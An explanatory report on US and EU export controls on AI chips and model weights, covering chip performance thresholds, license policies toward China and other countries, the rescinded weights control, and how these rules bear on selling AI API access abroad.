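# US and EU Export Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights, and What They Mean for Selling AI API Access Abroad

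## How export controls and sanctions work, and what an AI provider sells

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may have them. Sanctions are laws that restrict dealings with particular people, companies, governments and territories. The United States and the European Union have both. Many of the rules concern dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has progressively extended its export controls on the advanced chips that train and run AI models. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI.

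The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on dual-use exports. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions.

Many AI companies keep their models on servers they own or rent, and customers use them over the internet. Export law can affect these companies even though they ship nothing. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of its models for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also underlies the chip rules.

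### Chips, weights and answers

An AI company's business abroad can send three quite different things across a border.

A chip is a physical good that passes through customs and ends up in a building that an inspector can visit.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work. They are stored as a file, which can be sent abroad over a network without a customs inspection. Anyone who holds the weights can run or alter the model without asking the company that trained it.

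A customer who buys API access uses a model that stays on the provider's servers. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) A customer in Nairobi sends a question to a data center in Oregon, where the model computes an answer and sends back the text. The customer benefits from the chips and the weights without possessing either. The provider can also cut off access at short notice, whereas a chip seller usually can't stop a buyer from using the chip.

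US export law treats chips, model weights and services differently. BIS's *Part 772*, which contains the EAR's definitions, defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. A chip is a commodity, but weights are harder to classify. When BIS added certain weights to its control list in January 2025, it classified them as technology, which *Part 772* defines as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed that entry in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The definition of an item does not include services.

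### What counts as an export

The EAR apply only to items and activities that are "subject to" them. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers some foreign-made goods. A foreign product comes under the EAR if controlled US parts exceed a set share of its value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations such as Iran and Cuba. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment, so an AI chip made in Taiwan can be subject to US law. An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a license, but the exporter has to check whether it does.

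Four kinds of movement then matter.

An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. A manufacturer that flies a server from California to Frankfurt has exported it. If the server only passes through Frankfurt on its way to Istanbul, the export is to Turkey.

A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A German distributor that resells the same server to a buyer in Kazakhstan needs to check US law, even though no American takes part in the sale.

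An **in-country transfer** is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A data center in Kuala Lumpur makes one when it hands its US chips to another Malaysian company. A change of use is enough on its own, even if the chips stay in the same rack.

A **deemed export** is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in Austin shows controlled design files to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the engineer has made an export to India. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The definition excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs, so the colleague may use a compiled program even when he may not read its source code.

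BIS also lists activities that are not exports. The most useful one for a technology company concerns encrypted data. A company that stores unclassified technology or software on a server in Ireland, for example, has not exported it if the data stay encrypted from end to end, the encryption meets a stated standard, and no outsider gets the means to decrypt them. The company also must not intentionally store the data in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A company needs authorization to send a password if it knows that the password will release the technology to someone who would need authorization to receive it.

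These definitions depend on somebody receiving a thing, or at least the means to open it. They suit chips and files better than services, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic shows. According to Just Security, the order extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, as deemed export rules do, but an ordinary user of a hosted model sees no source code.

### The four questions

Whatever the item, an exporter asks the same things about it. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide to using the regulations, sets them out in nearly these words:

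- What is it?
- Where is it going?
- Who will receive it?
- What will they do with it?

The Commerce Control List identifies items by a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The list has ten categories, each with five groups, and an ECCN gives the category first and the group second. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In 4E091, the former entry for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99. Most consumer goods are EAR99.

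The code gives a reason for control, and that reason and the destination together determine whether an export needs a license. BIS publishes a chart with countries down one side and reasons for control along the top. An X in a cell means the export needs a license. Some codes, and the most heavily embargoed countries, have separate rules that are not in the chart.

Whether an item needs a license depends partly on who will receive it. BIS names people and companies, mainly on its Entity List, that nobody may supply with items subject to the EAR without a license. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters also need a license to send advanced computing items to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, regardless of where the company itself is located.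 A seller who checks only the delivery address would therefore miss that a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary requires a license.

The last question is about end use, such as weapons development. Restrictions on end users and end uses can apply to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, which are not on the control list. Lawyers call these catch-all controls.

BIS also asks what else the customer does, a fifth question that people often leave out of summaries. US persons may not support the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, and support includes contracting, financing and freight forwarding. This narrow prohibition can apply even when the software or technology involved is public and otherwise outside the EAR, so US export law does not always require a controlled item.

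### Licenses and how BIS decides on them

A license is permission from BIS for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. A license exception is a standing permission, written into the regulations, for transactions that would otherwise need a license. An exporter must meet the exception's conditions but does not have to apply for it. Exceptions mostly cover license requirements based on the control list and the destination country, and generally do not permit transactions that involve a forbidden end user or end use.

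When an exporter applies for a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts by assuming it will refuse, and the applicant has to show why its case is different. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies weigh the facts of the application without presuming denial, though they may still refuse.

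In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, and of chips with up to similar performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers will not wait longer for their orders. The license requirement did not change, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed.

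The same rule treats exports and reexports differently. The softer policy covers only exports from the United States, so the presumption of denial still applies if a distributor in a third country wants to reexport the identical chip to China.

### What "knowledge" means

Some duties apply regardless of what the exporter knew. A company that classifies its product under the wrong code, for example, still needs the license that the right code requires. Other duties depend on what the exporter knew, and for these, a seller's checks on its customers matter legally.

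The EAR define knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does. The definition covers positive knowledge and also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. An official may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. Suppose a new company in Malaysia with no visible business orders thousands of AI chips and asks the seller to send the invoices to Shenzhen. The seller cannot protect itself by not asking why.

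NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, says this standard targets "willful blindness" and gives the practical test as "What did you really think was happening?" The standard's wording has been in the EAR since 1996 and in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988, where it covers companies that pay bribes through agents. Little of this long experience with the standard concerns cloud services.

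The newest chip controls, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), restrict chip supplies to foreign data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement applies when the exporter has knowledge of that use at the time of the transaction.

BIS can also require a license without establishing what a company knew. It can send an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a license for specified exports, without first publishing a rule. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and that the government does not make them public. A company's competitors may therefore not know that the restriction exists.

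### How sanctions differ

Export controls are organized around items, while sanctions target people or places. BIS describes OFAC's work as blocking the assets of sanctioned countries, administering embargoes, and controlling US persons' participation in transactions with particular countries or their nationals. OFAC also keeps a list of specially designated nationals, who are people and companies whose property US persons must freeze and with whom they generally may not deal.

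Sanctions can therefore apply to a service that involves no controlled item. A US accountant who prepares a tax return for a designated businessman violates sanctions unless OFAC has authorized the work or an exemption applies, even though tax advice is not on any control list. The same rule applies to selling him a subscription to a hosted AI model.

The two kinds of list are easy to confuse, but the difference matters to a seller of API access. An Entity List entry restricts the supply of items subject to the EAR, but does not by itself forbid selling the listed company a pure service. An OFAC designation generally forbids both supplying those items and selling services. Clearance under one system also does not carry over to the other. For example, a BIS license exception does not normally authorize a transaction that another agency has the power to license.

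### Who decides

In the United States, BIS decides on export licenses, in consultation with other departments such as State, Defense and Energy, and OFAC decides on sanctions licenses. More senior parts of government can also set policy. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. Export control rules can take effect without warning because they are exempt from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. Both the January and the November rules took effect on the day of publication.

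In the EU, by contrast, the Dual-Use Regulation and its common control list apply directly in every member state, but national authorities handle licensing. An exporter in Germany, for example, applies to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control rather than to an EU office. Similarly, the Council of the EU adopts sanctions, and national authorities license exemptions and enforce the rules. Administrative practice can therefore differ among the 27 member states under the same regulation.

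A company active in both the US and the EU has to satisfy both systems. BIS states explicitly that complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse anyone from the other.

### The puzzle of API access

For years, BIS did not consider it an export when a company let foreigners use software on a US server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position for rented computing power.

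The Commerce Department has apparently used export control law to stop API services, although they look like the clearest case for the relaxed view. The chips stay in the data center, the weights stay on the provider's disks, and only prompts and responses pass between the provider and the customer. Which of these rules apply to API access if it moves no item?

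## Performance thresholds for AI chips and where the chips may go

A provider of API access does not export chips to its customers, but it needs chips in a data center. If the data center is outside the United States, US export rules affect whether its owner can buy them. This depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters.

### How the regulation measures a chip

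ECCN 3A090 is the control list entry for advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the entry in full. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed at multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running an AI model consists mostly of such steps. The industry counts each one as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. Data sheets usually count this way already, so an exporter can normally multiply the data sheet's figure for operations per second by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied, such as 8 or 16 bits. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their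 scores.

For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. So does a chip that performs 300 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers.

Many chips work at several bit lengths, and the rules use the highest resulting TPP. Some chips can also skip zeros in "sparse" data, which can double the speed listed on the data sheet. TPP is based on the speed for dense data instead.

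The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips, count toward the area, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets both conditions in any one row of this table:

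| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. It applies when the memory's bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its package. It does not apply to memory that already shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

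ECCN 4A090 covers computers and related equipment that contain a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. Without it, a company could export a controlled chip by mounting it in a server. Some equipment is classified under a different code because of another feature, such as encryption. In 2023, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries so that the chip controls still apply when such equipment contains a controlled chip.

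Paragraphs .a and .b do not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor markets it for data centers. At 4,800 or more, the entry covers even gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for instance, performs about 660 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300. License exceptions may still allow exports of such a card. The same exceptions are available for data center chips in paragraph .b but not for those in paragraph .a, so the controls on .b chips are lighter.

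### The sums for three Nvidia chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models. The table applies the formula to three of them. The H100 dates from 2022, and its figures are for the server version. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The B200 belongs to the later Blackwell generation.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP (operations × 8) | Performance density | Paragraph |
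|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Neither .a nor .b |
| B200 | About 4,500 | About 36,000 | Not needed | 3A090.a |

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparse data. The dense figure is half that, which gives a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The die measures 814 square millimeters, so the H100 would also meet the density test in 3A090.a.2. The B200's TPP is more than seven times the threshold, so its density does not need to be calculated.

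The H20 figures are the commonly reported ones and assume the same die size as the H100. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold in 3A090.b.1, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold in 3A090.b.2, so neither provision applies. A chip 2 percent faster on the same die would have fallen under paragraph .b.

### How the test changed

BIS introduced entry 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that took effect in stages from October 7, 2022. The entry originally covered chips with a processing performance score of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer rate matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

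Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for China. It cut their transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second and left their processing performance for AI work largely unchanged. Chinese companies could then legally buy chips that calculated about as fast as the ones BIS had restricted.

BIS closed this gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the old test with the current paragraphs .a and .b. These no longer use the transfer rate, which also makes the calculations easier. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but said it was changing the text of 3A090 to simplify the calculations.

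The density test prevents a different workaround, which is splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a designer split the H100 into four chips, each with a quarter of the performance and silicon. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would fall under 3A090.a.2. To keep a chip with a TPP of 4,799 out of paragraph .a, the designer would have to spread it over more than 810 square millimeters of modern silicon, almost the size of a whole H100. Even then the chip would fall under paragraph .b.

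The 2023 rule extended the 2022 chip controls beyond China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also in Groups A:5 or A:6, which list closer partners. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries added. The D groups overlap, but broadly, D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns and D:4 lists those that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most buyers in the added countries. It kept a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and for companies headquartered there.

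Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. The chip calculates more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers users' requests, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory speed.

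In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The thresholds in 3A090 stayed the same, so a chip that falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b can still need a license.

### The country tiers that BIS never enforced

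In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Until then, most countries could receive advanced chips without a license. The new rule required a license worldwide for 3A090.a chips and the matching computers, including chips that came under US law only through the foreign direct product rule, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. License exceptions then divided countries into groups that commentators called tiers.

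The top tier consisted of 18 allies and partners, which could receive advanced chips under an exception described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where buyers could receive limited computing power under a separate exception and otherwise needed a license or a special authorization. Countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could use neither exception.

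Data center operators could also apply for "validated end user" status. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get one authorization to build data centers in many places, instead of applying for a license each time. This option would have favored large American cloud companies over local operators in the middle tier.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives May 15, 2025 as the general compliance date for the rule. That month, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 and stated that it "has never been enforced." In the meantime, exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations still mattered.

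Two pieces survived, according to Morrison Foerster: an exception for companies that need advanced chips to develop, produce or store such chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Sales to China and Macau since January 2026

The rule of January 15, 2026 moved some license applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP of less than 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. 3A090 does not include memory bandwidth in its criteria.

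Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it is well below both ceilings. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another example, barely fits. It performs about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 20,920, and has a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits. The TPP ceiling for case-by-case review is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 at which 3A090.a begins, so the rule made it possible to license chips that BIS had tried to keep out of China since 2022.

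An applicant that wants case-by-case review then has to go through these steps:

1. **Describe the chip.** The applicant reports its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption, and explains any change since launch. It also reports how many units it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
2. **Show that US buyers come first.** Exports to China must not delay any US order for the applicant's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better quality for US users.
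3. **Stay within the volume cap.** Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the volume shipped to US customers.
4. **Rule out forbidden users and uses.** The chips must not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programs or to parties on the Entity List. None of them may use the chips remotely either.
5. **Account for the data center.** The applicant describes its physical security and its customer checks. It also lists any intended remote users from eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran, including companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
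6. **Have the chips tested.** An independent laboratory must confirm the specifications before any shipment leaves the United States.

BIS measures the volume cap in TPP, but counting chips would give the same answer because the comparison is always with the same product. Suppose a company has shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers since the product went on sale. Their combined TPP is about 6.33 billion, so the company could export up to half that, about 3.17 billion TPP or 200,000 H200s, to China and Macau. The cap has no fixed ceiling, so a later application can cover more chips if US sales grow.

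The cap also rules out selling a chip made only for China, as Nvidia had done twice, because exports are limited to half of a chip's US sales and such a chip has none. BIS also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Read literally, these conditions favor exports of the H200, a mainstream product, over a weaker chip designed for Chinese buyers.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. Because the testing must happen in the United States and the policy covers only exports from there, a chip made in Taiwan must be shipped to the United States before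 it can go to China.

Some license conditions continue after delivery. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. This condition restricts the transfer of weights whether or not they have their own entry on the control list.

An applicant that cannot certify all this faces the presumption of denial.

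The public has no complete record of what BIS has approved under the rule. BIS told commenters in 2023 that US law requires it to withhold certain license information unless it finds that disclosure is in the national interest. Even an approval would not show that the chips arrived, because the exporter still has to pass the laboratory test and the buyer has to be able to import them.

### The headquarters test

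A Chinese company can also use chips outside China, for example by setting up a subsidiary with a data center in Malaysia. Since November 17, 2023, the license requirement has covered such a subsidiary, because it applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

For a year, many people in the industry were unsure whether this requirement still applied to the most powerful chips, because BIS had rearranged its regulations. The headquarters requirement was originally a restriction on end users, in section 744.23. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to section 742.6 for chips in paragraph .a and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, an exporter could argue that the headquarters requirement no longer applied either.

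BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of May 31, 2026. BIS had suspended only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, and the headquarters test predates that rule, so the test still applies. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

By contrast, NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says that the administration had "left the door open" for a year and that it is unclear how many chips companies exported in that time. BIS's reading fits the structure of the regulations better. The requirement for the weaker chips in paragraph .b had never moved from section 744.23, so under the permissive reading an exporter would have needed a license to send a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia a weak chip but not a strong one. Still, BIS took a year to state its reading publicly, and it did not order companies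 to undo what they had done. It said bona fide data center operators that otherwise follow the regulations could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

Together, the headquarters test and the January 2026 rule now make the license policy more favorable for Chinese buyers at home than abroad. If a company in Shenzhen wants H200s for a data center in China, BIS will consider the application case by case, but it keeps the presumption of denial if the company wants them for its subsidiary in Malaysia.

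To apply the headquarters test, Crowell & Moring advises exporters to include beneficial ownership in their checks.

### Licenses for five more countries

On November 19, 2026, BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule with a shorter list of destinations. The older requirement for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 is back in place for 3A090.a chips. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion," meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone else. (Readers of the rule will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they expect "artificial intelligence," because an executive order changed the government's terminology.)

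The new requirement does not apply if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. According to Morrison Foerster, this exclusion can cover either the ultimate consignee, who receives the chips, or the end user. The firm also says that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file reports.

Suppose three companies each order B200s for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The first is the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, and its supplier needs no license under the five-country requirement if it files the reports. The second is a Malaysian company, and its supplier needs a license. The third is a subsidiary of a German company, and its supplier also needs a license, even though the supplier could generally ship the same chips to the parent in Frankfurt without one.

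An American AI company that owns its servers in Singapore can therefore expand there more easily than a local competitor. If it rents servers from a Singaporean operator, it cannot assume that the exclusion applies, because the operator takes delivery of the chips.

The other rules still apply despite the exclusion, so even an American owner has to consider the separate license requirement for data centers that rent out computing power.

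The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The November rule gave shipments already on their way only a conditional 30-day grace period. An AI provider planning a data center abroad therefore has to allow for the chance that the host country will be added to the list before the chips arrive.

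### Why the rules cover chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule can make a chip subject to US export law even if it never enters the United States, such as when it goes from a Taiwanese factory to a data center in Singapore.

The version for advanced chips has two parts, the first of which concerns the item being sold. The item must be a chip powerful enough to meet the limits in 3A090, or finished equipment that contains one. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component, such as a production machine, is a product of US technology or software. Advanced chip plants depend on American manufacturing equipment, so their most powerful chips generally meet this condition, whoever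 designed them.

The second part concerns the destination. The 2022 version of the rule was aimed at China. In 2023, BIS extended it to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, with the same exceptions as for the license requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule made it worldwide in January 2025. Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it rescinded the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

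The controls apply worldwide, but not every shipment needs a license. If TSMC ships an advanced chip to a German company in Munich, the chip is subject to the EAR, but the supplier generally needs no license. The supplier does need one if the buyer belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing, because the headquarters test then applies. Both results would be the same if the chip came from California.

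A chip factory may not know how powerful a customer's chip is, because it works from someone else's design. BIS therefore requires a factory or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Advanced logic chips are broadly those made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more modern one.

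Under the rules BIS set out in early 2025, the manufacturer could overcome the presumption in three ways, but not with a customer's statement alone. It could rely on a data sheet from a chip designer that BIS had approved or authorized. If it packaged the chip itself outside the D:5 countries and Macau, it could attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has about 80 billion). It could also rely on the same kind of attestation from an approved packaging company. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

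In November 2026 BIS reduced these options for certain designers that it has not approved or authorized. Morrison Foerster says the remaining options depend on where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based. If advanced chips need a license to be shipped to a designer's country, that designer may therefore find it harder to have even a modest chip made at a Taiwanese factory.

Some customers face export restrictions regardless of the chip's performance. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List with a footnote 4 designation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that factories need a license to deliver chips they make for these companies. This requirement covers foreign factories that use the relevant US technology, so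 a listed Chinese designer cannot avoid US law by having its chips made in Taiwan.

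## The control on model weights, from 2025 to its removal

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model, but they do not stop anyone from sending a finished model abroad. In January 2025, BIS tried to control such exports by adding ECCN 4E091, the first entry for model weights, to the US control list. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. Its definitions still matter because they show how BIS distinguished sending someone a model from letting them use it.

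### Counting to 10^26

The entry covered the parameters, or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Performing that many operations would take 30,000 H100 chips a little over three months at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and cleaning data. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the arithmetic with a network of a single layer that has N parameters:

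1. The model processes one piece of training data. It multiplies and adds once per parameter, which makes 2N operations.
2. The training program works backward through the layer to calculate how each parameter should change. That takes twice as much work, or 4N operations.
3. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set with D pieces costs 6 × N × D.

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The table applies the formula to two open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, and to a hypothetical closed one.

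| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | 10^26 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Invented closed model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Because the entry counted operations, the estimate should use the number of parameters used per token.

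A developer could not get under the threshold by having one model write the training data for another. Suppose a company spent 6 × 10^25 operations training a new model, and a fifth of that training used unpublished text from the company's older closed model, which had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Because the share was above 10 percent, the company would have had to add the operations spent training the older model and generating the text. The total would have been more than 1.1 × 10^26, which was over the threshold. If the older model's weights had been public, the company would have added only the operations spent generating the text.

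### Open models and the closed models behind them

The entry did not cover published weights, however much computing went into them. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. It cited small companies that build translation software on open models as an example.

When a company trained a published model further and kept the result private, the entry covered the new weights only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list had 2.5 × 10^25.) For instance, a company could add 1.5 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 and export the result freely, although the total would be above 10^26.

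The most unusual exclusion was for closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert such a model. The test compared the computing power used in training rather than the models themselves. An exporter had to work out how many operations it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open one. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was excluded from the control. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the control did not apply to a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

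In effect, the threshold could rise but not fall. The open model could come from any publisher, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American companies from a US license requirement by publishing a strong enough model. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance, if any existed, or ask BIS for a ruling.

### Who could receive the weights

Exporters needed a license to send covered weights anywhere in the world. BIS would presume approval for the 18 allies and partners in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, and denial everywhere else.

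The requirement also covered models that no American had trained. A foreign direct product rule for weights treated a data center as a factory and its chips as major components. If the chips were controlled and subject to the EAR, so were any weights trained on them, even after further training on other hardware.

Suppose a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Sweden, and a Polish bank wanted a copy for its own servers. The French company would have needed a US license to send the weights from one EU country to another, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Poland was not among the 10 of 27 EU members in the top tier.

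One license exception let a company headquartered in the top tier receive the weights in any country outside Group D:5 and Macau if it stored them in a secure enough building. The French company could therefore have kept a copy in its own data center in Warsaw. A separate provision let companies from the United States and the top tier employ foreign engineers on these models without deemed export licenses.

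The storage conditions are in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of the regulation. They were demanding:

- The building had to meet the security standards that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- The rooms with the servers could not have windows. The site needed either patrolling guards at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.
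- The weights had to be on machines that held no other organization's data.
- The operator had to screen staff, and to exclude people who had worked for the government or military of a D:5 country from unescorted access.
- The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights, even indirectly.

The last condition required any interface fast enough to leak the whole model within six months to be a narrow API secured against attempts to extract the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Leaking it in six months would require an output of about 127 kilobytes per second, or roughly 32,000 tokens of text per second. A large commercial service can easily produce more than that, so its API would have needed this protection.

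BIS wrote that the rule "imposes no new restrictions" on customers' access to models through applications and APIs. The Polish bank could therefore have bought API access to a model whose weights it could not have received.

### The case for controlling weights, and the objections

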